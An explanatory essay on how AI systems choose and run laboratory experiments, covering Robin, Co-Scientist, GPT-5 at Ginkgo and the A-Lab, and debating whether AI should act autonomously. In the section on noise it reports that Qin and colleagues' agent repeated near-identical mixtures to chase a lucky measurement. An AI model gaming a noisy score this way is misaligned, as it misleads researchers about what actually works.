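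Akke and colleagues studied how language models choose the next experiment and how well they do it. They ran five recent models on seven biochemical datasets. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but none clearly outperformed the average statistical method overall. Exploration came up in 92% of the models' written reasoning, yet they kept choosing candidates close to ones they had already tested.

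The language models' beliefs also moved too far with each new batch of results and then tended to move back. Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't predict which way her beliefs will move next. Before experiment X, for example, the researcher thinks the probability of the calcium hypothesis is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.1, which average to her current 0.5.

This could also explain Gupta and colleagues' finding. Shuffling the results leaves the same genes in the prompt, so a model that stays close to what is in its prompt might choose similar genes either way. When Akke and colleagues removed the raw results and let the models consult a statistical tool instead, the models explored more, but their scores did not reliably improve.

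Language models did better in other tests from 2026. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that mixed dyes to match three target colours, with 48 attempts at each. An agent using Claude Opus 5 matched them in 10, 23 and 11 attempts. Bayesian optimisation took 21 and 34 attempts for the first two and never matched the third. The agent didn't know that the task involved colour, so it could not rely on knowledge of dyes. It wrote programs to fit curves to the measurements and changed its approach as data came in. Each method had only one run per colour, and the optimiser spent its first 12 attempts on random mixtures, so a different setup might have narrowed the gap.

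Kuroki and colleagues also let language models choose the experiments for their 20 mechanisms. Separate software then picked the mechanism that best fitted the data, so the score depended only on how useful the experiments were. Gemini 3.1 Pro's experiments led to the right mechanism 61% of the time, compared with 46.5% for experiments spread evenly over the possible conditions and 42.5% for Bayesian optimisation. The weakest language model scored 39.5%. The information-gain calculation did best. It had an advantage over the optimiser because it simulated the mechanisms. That is also its appeal, because when people can write their hypotheses as equations, a computer can work out which experiment would tell them apart.

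The approaches can also be combined. Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design*, tried this on 24 tasks in which a plant-based recipe had to match the nutrients of an animal product. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ingredients, and Bayesian optimisation set the amounts. The table shows how far the recipes were from the target after 30 attempts, so lower is better.

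| Measurements | Language model alone | Language model and optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Noisy | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Bayesian optimisation alone scored about 0.51 with exact measurements. Noise affected the language model most, and it stopped improving after its first batch of three recipes. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, did as well alone as with the optimiser when measurements were exact. When measurements were noisy, GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse alone than with the optimiser, while Gemini 4 Argon did only slightly worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

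One risk of sharing the work is that the language model may leave out an ingredient, and the optimiser then can't find the right amount of it. In a separate simulation by Thomas and colleagues, an expert who usually picked the wrong variables made the search worse than random testing.

In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues gave three language models the ability to run code, and none set up Bayesian optimisation, even when told that the software was installed. Developers can instead build systems that combine the two. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation. The model raised the yield of a real chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments.

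### What the mathematics leaves out

The formula for information gain does not include cost. If experiment X cost 100 times as much as Y, Y would give more information for the money, even though it gives little in total. Dividing the gain by the price corrects for this, provided that somebody can put a price on everything the experiment uses, including people's time.

Ethics and side effects are harder to quantify. A dose that might poison patients could settle a question quickly, and the formula would rank that experiment highly because it has no term for harm. Bayesian optimisation has the same problem, since a score based on living cells doesn't measure what the drug does to the liver. People can add a penalty for harm or remove dangerous experiments from the list, but only for dangers they have thought of.

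Somebody also has to specify which uncertainty matters. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* discusses "nuisance parameters", quantities that a model needs but the researcher does not want to learn about. The exact growth rate of the eye cells could be one. If she does not exclude it from what the system tries to learn, the system may spend its budget measuring it very precisely.

Most seriously, the calculation omits any hypothesis that nobody listed. Suppose a contaminated bottle of nutrients is killing the cells, and neither drug can help. Experiment X fails, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of the energy hypothesis to 0.9. A second failure raises it to almost 0.99. The arithmetic is correct, but it divides all the probability between two false explanations. The researcher could add "something else" to the list, but she would then have to say what that predicts. A language model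 might suggest contamination, which is a good reason to use one. Kuroki and colleagues did not test how well language models suggest unlisted hypotheses, because they gave the models a fixed list of mechanisms.

### Why biology is slower than mathematics

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) compares biology with mathematics and programming, where checking a candidate solution often takes almost no time or money. In those fields, AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

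One round of the eye-cell experiment takes three days, enough time for a computer that checks one program per second to check 259,200. Choosing each experiment faster wouldn't save much time. In Qin and colleagues' laboratory, choosing a mixture took 16 to 19 seconds, while making and measuring it took about four and a half minutes. With living cells, almost all the time is spent waiting to see whether they live or die. The main way to save time is to choose tests that make later ones unnecessary.

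Noise makes each of those tests less useful. If experiment X gave the wrong result one time in five, its expected information gain would fall from 0.53 to 0.17 bits. The researcher would learn slightly less from three noisy runs than from one reliable run.

Noise is especially misleading for a system that seeks results. Suppose 96 drugs all keep exactly 70% of the cells alive, but the counts are typically off by 5 percentage points. The best of the 96 wells would show about 82% on average, enough for the robots to report success and stop. Repeating the test would expose the mistake if the system averaged the readings. Qin and colleagues' agent instead used repeats to try for a lucky measurement. It kept making nearly identical mixtures once it had concluded that only noise separated it from a better score.

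Even a reliable result would show only that the drug protects cells from a chemical in a dish. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the drug can reach the back of the eye, or whether the disease kills cells in the same way as the chemical. To find out, she would need tests in animals and then in patients, where a single round can take years.

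## What AI systems have done in the laboratory, and what people did

An experiment involves at least four jobs: setting the goal, choosing what to test, carrying out the test and judging the result. News reports often credit an AI system with a whole discovery when it did only one or two of these jobs. In the best-known medical projects so far, people did all the physical work.

### Robin and dry macular degeneration

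Robin, a system built by the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, is a real counterpart to the eye-disease researcher. It looks for new uses for existing drugs. FutureHouse tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, which has few treatments and is a leading cause of irreversible blindness. The study appeared in Nature on 19 May 2026, a year after FutureHouse first announced the results.

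*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow that coordinates three agents. Crow searches and summarises the scientific literature, Falcon writes longer reports on individual drugs, and Finch analyses laboratory data.

*Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes each step of the process. People gave Robin the name of the disease. Robin wrote questions about it, Crow answered them from published research, and Robin used the answers to list ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease. Crow then designed laboratory tests for each mechanism, and a language model ranked the designs by comparing them two at a time.

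The winning design concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells swallow debris from neighboring light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, and the disease develops when they fail. Robin's hypothesis was that a drug that made them swallow more debris might help.

Robin found 30 drugs that might have this effect. Falcon wrote a report on each, covering why it might work and its limitations, and a language model ranked the reports in another tournament. People reviewed the list and tested ten drugs on human cells. They uploaded the results to Robin and specified the type of analysis. Finch found that a research compound called Y-27632 had nearly doubled phagocytosis.

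Robin then proposed an experiment to find which genes the compound made more or less active. People ran this one too, and Finch found that the activity of a gene called ABCA1 had tripled. ABCA1 helps cells pump out fats, and researchers had already linked it to the risk of macular degeneration.

Robin also used the results of the first round of drug tests to propose a second set of candidates. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. According to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026), the drug raised phagocytosis to 1.89 times the level in cells that received only the solvent.

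That figure came from Finch. When people analysed the data, they got 1.75. Both figures suggest that the drug works in a dish, but the difference shows that the result depends partly on the analysis. An earlier news report, BGR's *This AI System Found A Potential Cure For Blindness*, gave an increase of 7.5 times, about four times the later figure.

### How much of the discovery was Robin's

FutureHouse describes the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven because Robin produced the hypotheses, chose the experiments, did the data analyses and made the main figures. But people chose the disease, reviewed the drugs before testing them, picked the type of analysis and decided when a candidate was good enough to stop the search. People also wrote the paper, according to FutureHouse co-founder Andrew White in Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. Robin is at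 most level 2 on Li and colleagues' scale because it could not run a physical experiment.

The Robin team estimates that the system cut the mental work of one discovery cycle from around 900 human hours to less than two. The estimate covers tasks like reading papers and analysing data, but not the time people spent growing cells and testing drugs on them.

Scientists also disagree about how new the idea was. Ripasudil and Y-27632 both block an enzyme called Rho kinase, and a 2017 review had already discussed this enzyme as a possible drug target for diseases of the retina. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who was not involved in the work, told Tran that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replies that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed this type of drug for the dry form of the disease. These positions are compatible, because specialists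 could readily accept an idea that none of them had written down.

FutureHouse's May 2026 update reports that Robin also suggested KL001, an experimental drug that would increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse knows of no earlier proposal for this mechanism. Nobody has given KL001 to a person, so it would need much more safety testing than ripasudil.

Neither drug is a cure yet. The experiments measured how much debris the cells swallowed in a dish, and nobody has tested whether either drug slows the loss of sight in patients. Ripasudil is further along because doctors already use it in the eye, but it would still have to go through clinical trials for this disease.

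### Co-Scientist, leukaemia and liver scarring

Google's Co-Scientist appeared in Nature on the same day as Robin. It is a more general system for producing hypotheses, built on Gemini models. A researcher describes a problem, and the system returns a research proposal.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes how the system's agents develop hypotheses. One agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, another groups similar ones so that the search stays broad, and a third criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and rates them with a system like the one used for chess players. Other agents combine and refine the winners, and a supervisor agent divides up the work. Most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases.

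In one test, researchers asked Co-Scientist for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Without further human input, it suggested KIRA6, which blocks an enzyme involved in cells' response to stress. Nobody had tested KIRA6 against this cancer before. In the laboratory, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells.

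That margin matters more than the killing, because many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish would also poison the patient. But cells in a dish have no liver, heart or immune system. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Co-Scientist team itself calls for rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

The liver study is unusual because a scientist competed against the system. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, was looking for drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how his team asked Co-Scientist about the role in the disease of epigenomic changes, which alter how active genes are without altering the genes themselves. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein that control these changes. Peltz reviewed the literature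 and chose two others.

The team tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny clusters of human cells that resemble liver tissue. They added a protein that causes scarring and measured how much collagen-producing tissue formed. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked the scarring without harming the cells. The drug against its third target didn't work and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets didn't reduce scarring.

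Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of the scientists' two did, but these numbers are very small. If exactly two of the five targets work, a random choice of three includes both 30% of the time. The result is stronger evidence that the drugs work than that Co-Scientist chooses targets better than scientists do. Three different drugs against one of the successful targets all worked, which makes a fluke less likely.

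The most promising drug was vorinostat, which US regulators have approved for cancer. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) states that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. The 91% refers to changes in how the cells' DNA was packaged, not to the amount of scar tissue. The team added the drugs at the same time as the protein that causes scarring, so the experiment tested prevention, but many patients already have scars when they see a doctor. Peltz told PsyPost that his team was testing whether vorinostat can reduce established fibrosis and was talking to drug companies about trying it as a treatment.

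Another Co-Scientist result was closer to a benchmark. Researchers asked it to explain a puzzle about bacteria that a team at Imperial College London had spent more than a decade solving. It reached the same answer in days. This shows the system can produce a good hypothesis, but the scientists already knew the right answer and had done the experiments.

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine wrote a commentary on both systems for Nature. He pointed out that the successful hypotheses mostly recombined facts already in the literature, according to Clinical Laboratory International. That makes them limited evidence of AI's ability to discover new biology, but a patient would benefit just as much from a recombined idea if it worked.

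### GPT-5 in a robot laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks went further by letting robots carry out the experiments. The goal was to make proteins more cheaply with cell-free protein synthesis, which uses cells' machinery without keeping the cells alive. Technicians grow bacteria, break them open and keep the liquid, called lysate. They add DNA that encodes the desired protein, along with chemicals that supply energy and building materials. Scientists use this method to make proteins quickly for research, and one company uses it to manufacture an antibody drug.

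The method is hard to optimise because a reaction has many ingredients and the best amount of each depends on the others. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the goal of producing a test protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much a reaction has made by its brightness.

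GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, with four copies of each, and used the remaining wells for controls and reference samples. Software checked each design and turned it into instructions for the robots. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notebook entries about what it had found and designed more plates.

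In total, the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes in six months. The main search used 480 plates in six rounds, and people changed the setup along the way:

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Adjusted the chemical stocks so that the robots could dispense them more accurately |
| 2 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the first results |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
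| 4 | 48 | Improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, more data and the paper describing the best published recipe |
| 5 | 62 | Kept a similar approach |
| 6 | 128 | Selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts |

GPT-5 contributed to some of these changes. In its first-round notes, it pointed out that copies of the same recipe gave very different results, with a typical spread of over 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the chemicals by hand, diluted some and replaced others, and brought the typical spread down to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients. Several ended up in the best recipes, including some that GPT-5 had proposed before seeing the published paper that found them useful. Staff could not buy most of the enzymes it suggested.

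The biggest improvement came in round four, when the staff changed almost everything at once. GPT-5 could now read papers and analyse data with code, but it was also working with better lysate and DNA. Nobody ran the old and new setups side by side, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

### What the format checks caught

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that controlled the robots, and GPT-5 only filled in a structured description of each plate, so it could not send the robots arbitrary instructions. Software then rejected any design with the wrong layout, missing controls, unavailable ingredients or volumes outside the allowed range. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail these checks.

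Two of the 480 plates turned out to have serious flaws after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had tried to change the amount of a required ingredient to make room for others, so the wells received too much liquid. The team added a check to stop this from happening again. In the other, code GPT-5 had written to convert nanolitres to microlitres divided by a million instead of a thousand. As a result, every well had only glucose and ribose as added ingredients, and none produced any protein.

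This is the same kind of error as in the eye-disease laboratory described earlier, where a wrong unit led to a wrong dose. It did little damage here because the failure was obvious and only one plate was lost. A slightly wrong recipe would have been harder to notice. The figure of two in 480 therefore includes only the serious flaws that people found, and does not measure whether the remaining plates were good choices.

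Smith and colleagues also tried to filter out poor designs by asking another language model to act as a senior scientist and criticise and score them. The scores were not clearly useful. Some of the best recipes came from designs the model had rated poorly, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring.

### Where the savings came from

The best recipe produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. The two figures are connected, because

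cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

The published recipe cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre, or $698 per gram. The new one cost about $1,283 per litre, about 23% less, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, or $422 per gram.

Much of the reduction in the mixture's cost came from Ginkgo's standard protocol rather than from GPT-5's choices. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the published recipe's cost. Ginkgo's protocol used less of both, with lysate at 25% of the mixture instead of 30%, and these amounts were the same in every recipe GPT-5 designed. Based on the prices in the paper, these smaller amounts account for roughly four fifths of the saving per litre. GPT-5 still had to find recipes that worked well with less lysate, and it chose the other ingredients, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein.

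The comparison also used the older recipe's published yield. Ginkgo had improved its own lysate, so some of the 27% increase could come from better lysate rather than a better recipe. Running the older recipe with Ginkgo's materials would have separated the two effects.

People made the measurements behind the headline figures. After the robots found promising recipes, staff retested some by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The winning recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in the robots' small wells. Yields in the wells were a rough guide to yields in tubes, and the recipe with the highest yield in the wells came only fifth among the six best in tubes.

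This retesting makes the result more believable, because the highest reading among 36,000 recipes could easily be a lucky one, like the best of the 96 identical drugs in the previous section. The six recipes that the paper lists as its best all cost between $422 and $470 per gram in tubes, so even the most expensive was about a third cheaper than the published record.

It is less clear how well the recipes work for other proteins. The team tried one of the six recipes on twelve others. Six of these proteins were made in large enough amounts for a standard laboratory test to detect, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The recipes may need further work for particular proteins.

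Cheaper proteins could make drug research less expensive, but the project did not search for a cure, test a treatment or study a disease. It is important because of how the work was divided. GPT-5 chose tens of thousands of real biological experiments and robots carried them out. People mostly prepared and loaded supplies during each run, but they did much more between runs.

### Robot scientists before language models

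Robots were choosing and running biology experiments long before GPT-5. Ross King and colleagues built a robot called Adam to study yeast, whose genes scientists know unusually well. *The Automation of Science* (2009) describes how Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to guess which genes code for certain enzymes. It then grew yeast strains that lacked those genes and compared their growth. Adam tested 20 hypotheses and found support for 12. A technician supplied materials and removed waste, and the team checked some of the conclusions by hand.

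King's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs against tropical diseases. It screened some compounds, learned which chemical structures seemed to work, and used those patterns to choose which compounds to test next. Eve helped to show that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient once common in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need. The laboratory result was promising but did not produce a new malaria treatment.

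King later moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where his group has added language models to this approach. In *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues describe agents that propose hypotheses about yeast, constrained by logical rules and the available equipment. Automated machines then grow the yeast and measure the chemicals in it. In one experiment, glutamate strengthened the effect of a substance called spermine, which slows the yeast's growth. This is new knowledge about yeast, and any medical use would be a long way off.

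### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California shows what can go wrong when software also judges the results. It makes inorganic powders that could be useful in products such as batteries. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted, in 17 days.

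People had chosen the targets from computer predictions of which materials should be stable. Software trained on published papers proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders and heated them in furnaces. The laboratory shone X-rays at each product. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged, and software compared each product's pattern with the one expected for the target. If too little of the target had formed, the system tried another recipe.

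Outside chemists soon questioned the results. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the products one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. They also found that the predictions gave every element its own position in the crystal, although different elements often share positions in real materials. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with shared positions.

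Nature has since published a correction to the original paper. The robots did make powders for 17 days with little human help, and the dispute was mainly about what those powders were. The software compared each powder's pattern with that of its target, so it could count a known material with a similar pattern as a success. The mistake was in judging the results, so more robots would not have fixed it.

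Robin's results were easier to trust in this respect because people reanalysed the same data. Ginkgo staff measured the best recipes in tubes. Chemists outside the project made the most important check of the A-Lab's work after it was published.

### The four jobs compared

| System | Who set the goal | Who chose the experiments | Who carried them out | Who judged the results | What the tests showed |
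|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | People | Robin, with people reviewing the list of drugs | People | Finch, with people checking | Eye cells in a dish swallowed more debris |
| Co-Scientist, in the liver study | People | Co-Scientist proposed three targets and a scientist chose two | People | People | Two of the AI's three targets worked in liver organoids |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | People | GPT-5, within limits set by staff | Robots, with people supplying them and retesting the best recipes | Software and GPT-5, then people | A test protein became 40% cheaper to make |
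| Adam | People | Adam's software | Robots, with a technician supplying them | Software, with people checking some results | Evidence about what certain yeast genes do |
| A-Lab in 2023 | People | Software | Robots | Software, then outside chemists | Robots could make powders unattended, but the claim of new materials did not hold up |

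## What is gained by letting AI act

People did much of the work in all of these projects. Some of it was essential, but it was slow, so laboratories have a reason to hand more of it to AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives a well-known argument that AI developers and users will do so. He was replying to the suggestion that AI should only work out what to do and leave people to do it.

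Gwern argues that an AI system that acts is worth more economically because it doesn't have to wait for people, and that it also becomes more intelligent because it can choose which data to learn from. If both claims are true, anyone who limits AI to answering questions risks losing to competitors who don't.

### The cost of waiting for people

The economic premise relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one step gets faster. If a step takes up a share p of the total time, removing it completely gives

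speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a person takes up half the time of each decision, better software cannot make the trading more than twice as fast. The faster the software gets, the larger the person's share of the time, and the more a firm gains by taking the person out of the decision.

The table applies the law to three kinds of test, supposing that a person takes an hour to approve each one.

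| Test | Time without a person | Time with an hour's wait | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixture in the colour-mixing laboratory described earlier | about 5 minutes | about 65 minutes | about 13 times as fast |
| One round of the eye-cell experiment | 72 hours | 73 hours | 1.4% faster |
| A drug trial lasting one year | 8,760 hours | 8,761 hours | 0.01% faster |

The economic premise is therefore strong for fast tests and weak for slow ones. An hour is optimistic, though, because people sleep and take weekends off. If the eye-cell results arrive on Friday evening and nobody looks at them until Monday morning, the round takes almost twice as long. Robots have to wait for people too. When a rack jams at night in the A-Lab, a graduate student gets an alert and may have to fix the problem from bed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science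 keep up?*

Gwern adds that people can make results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Biology has not reached that point. Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, had a project that kept failing, and his laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his conclusion that people will stay in the loop until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily residue that shouldn't be there. A chess program doesn't have this problem because everything relevant to the game is on the board.

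Gwern expects the commercial pressure to move to agents to remain, though he accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move. But the researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agents.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof of the learning premise. An agent can do everything a question-answering system can, because it can choose to only answer questions. It should therefore never do worse, and should do better whenever acting helps.

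The proof applies only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and plans far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. Real agents don't always meet these conditions, and the model that kept fetching a useless key did not.

A better reason to accept the premise is that some data are much more informative than others. Suppose the researcher wants to find the dose at which a drug starts killing cells, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she chose doses at random, she would need roughly 1,000 tests. If she always tested the middle of the remaining range, she would need 10, because each result would rule out half of it. In general, if she will accept an error of ε, the number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ε with random doses and to log(1/ε) with doses that halve the range.

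However, this gain comes from using earlier results to choose later tests, regardless of who approves them. With 96 wells per plate, the researcher could space the doses on the first plate evenly, then space those on the second within the gap where the cells start to die. The two plates would locate the dose to within about one part in 9,400, and she could inspect the results between them. A question-answering system could recommend the doses for both plates, so the example supports feedback more than autonomy.

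Autonomy matters more when learning takes too many decisions for people to review. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. That made it about as good as a professional, and playing against itself then made it superhuman. Gwern also describes a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so the system has to try its best movement, see what happens and improve on it.

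These examples have cheap, clear feedback, which medicine usually lacks. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, reports the journalist Kelsey Piper's view that language models are good at tasks with checkable answers, while curing cancer involves many tasks that lack them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, need more computation to train and can require more data overall, and extra data are much more expensive to collect in a wet laboratory than in a game.

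Letting AI act could produce data that people don't collect. People avoid experiments that look stupid, so a model trained only on their data learns little about how those experiments would turn out. An AI could use robots to run some of them and record the failures, which scientists often leave unpublished.

### The view that intelligence is missing

Even if Gwern is right on both counts, autonomous agents might do little to speed up cures, depending on what is holding medicine back.

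Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "intelligence-limited". He thinks most Nobel Prizes in biology have gone to people who connected separate areas of the field, and that running more experiments might produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough.

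In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the argument in more detail. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress.

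Amodei thinks talent limits the number of such discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI researchers could work on them at the same time. Amodei guesses that this would increase the rate of discovery at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

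CRISPR is good evidence that scientists overlook useful things, but it was chosen in hindsight. Nobody knows how many other oddities of bacteria would have produced nothing useful. Amodei also says that promising ideas often wait years for support from other scientists, as mRNA vaccines did. More intelligence might not have helped with the vaccines, because somebody already had the idea.

Amodei's argument doesn't strictly require robots to run without people. He says the AI could control the robots or tell people which experiments to do, as a senior scientist tells graduate students. But people could not keep up with millions of fast AI researchers, so waiting for them would soon become a problem again. Amodei also doubts that even this AI could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and living things grow at their own speed.

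### The view that data are missing

Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, is frustrated that drug development fails about 90% of the time. He told Scientific American that researchers could respond by automating experiments and running far more of them at the same failure rate, or by building a more precise model of each disease, which his institute prefers. He points out that AlphaFold worked because its developers had a large, relevant and carefully checked dataset. He fears that researchers short of money will train AI on whatever data they can find.

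McCarty gives examples of how little biologists can predict. Nobody really knows whether a plant gene put into a common bacterium will make a working protein until someone tries it. When scientists removed a gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. A more intelligent system could not explain the difference if nobody had measured its cause.

Where scientists take the measurement also matters. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that before a breast tumour spreads, it sends signals through the blood that prepare other organs for the cancer. Researchers still need living animals to study this.

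Amodei accepts that biology lacks good data but expects AI to invent better ways of collecting it. McCarty thinks researchers need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can reach its full potential. They disagree mostly about what has to come first. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already asking biotechnology companies for drug data, and Anthropic had opened its own wet laboratory, according to a report by The Information summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*.

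This view partly supports autonomy. Robots can collect enormous amounts of data, and the company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. But if cells in a dish are a poor model of a disease, running more experiments on them won't improve the model.

### The view that institutions are in the way

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks medicine already has enough intelligence. Her *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020. Yet new drug approvals have stayed roughly flat for decades.

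Javorsky blames the systems that turn discoveries into treatments. Halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020, is still unavailable to patients. She says this is because companies earn little from new antibiotics, which doctors have to use sparingly. She also criticises US drug rules for relying on a drug's average effect. A drug that works extremely well in 30% of patients could fail its trial because it does nothing for the others.

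Javorsky wants more money for specialised AI that already helps, such as programs that find breast cancer in scans or predict whether a compound will be toxic. These programs answer a question and take no further action. If she is right, medicine can gain a great deal from AI without letting it run a laboratory.

Some of Javorsky's evidence is weaker than the rest. The growth of medical knowledge doesn't mean that anyone can connect it all, as Beam and Amodei want AI to do. Her summary of the essay describes cancer mortality as largely flat, but Amodei says that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate they would drop by a third in 20 years. Progress differs greatly between cancers. For oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, Javorsky found that five-year survival had risen only from 20% to 21.9% in 14 years.

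She also compares the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute with the $540 billion projected to be spent on building superintelligence in 2026. However, investors who stopped paying for AI would not necessarily pay for cancer research instead.

In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky said there are more scientists than the available laboratories can support. This is a good argument against needing the AI that Amodei imagines as a "country of geniuses". It is also an argument for making experiments cheaper, which robots might do.

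The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with her about incentives. But he argues in *F Cancer* that she underestimates the need for better algorithms, because today's AI reasons too poorly about chemistry and biology.

### Which stages a faster laboratory shortens

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Much of that time comes after the laboratory work. The figures below for the three trial phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

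| Stage | Purpose | Length | Share that move on | Does a faster laboratory shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Find a promising drug and test it before giving it to people | Often several years | Few | Yes, but cells and animals still need time |
| Phase 1, 20 to 100 people | Check safety and find a dose | Several months | About 70% | No |
| Phase 2, up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug seems to work | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No |
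| Phase 3, 300 to 3,000 patients | Confirm that it works and is safe | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | No |
| FDA review | Decide whether to approve it | Several months or more | Varies | No |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives 6% to 7%, so about 93 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials fail before the end of Phase 3.

Nexithon Technologies' *The CEO Swallowed His Own AI-Designed Painkiller* (2026) reports that Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, took only four months to go from nominating a painkiller called ISM9528 as a drug candidate to giving it to a person. The only volunteer in the trial was the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, who took three increasing doses over nine days. The trial showed how long the drug stayed in his body, but not whether it relieves pain, and a trial with one volunteer gives little evidence about safety for anyone else.

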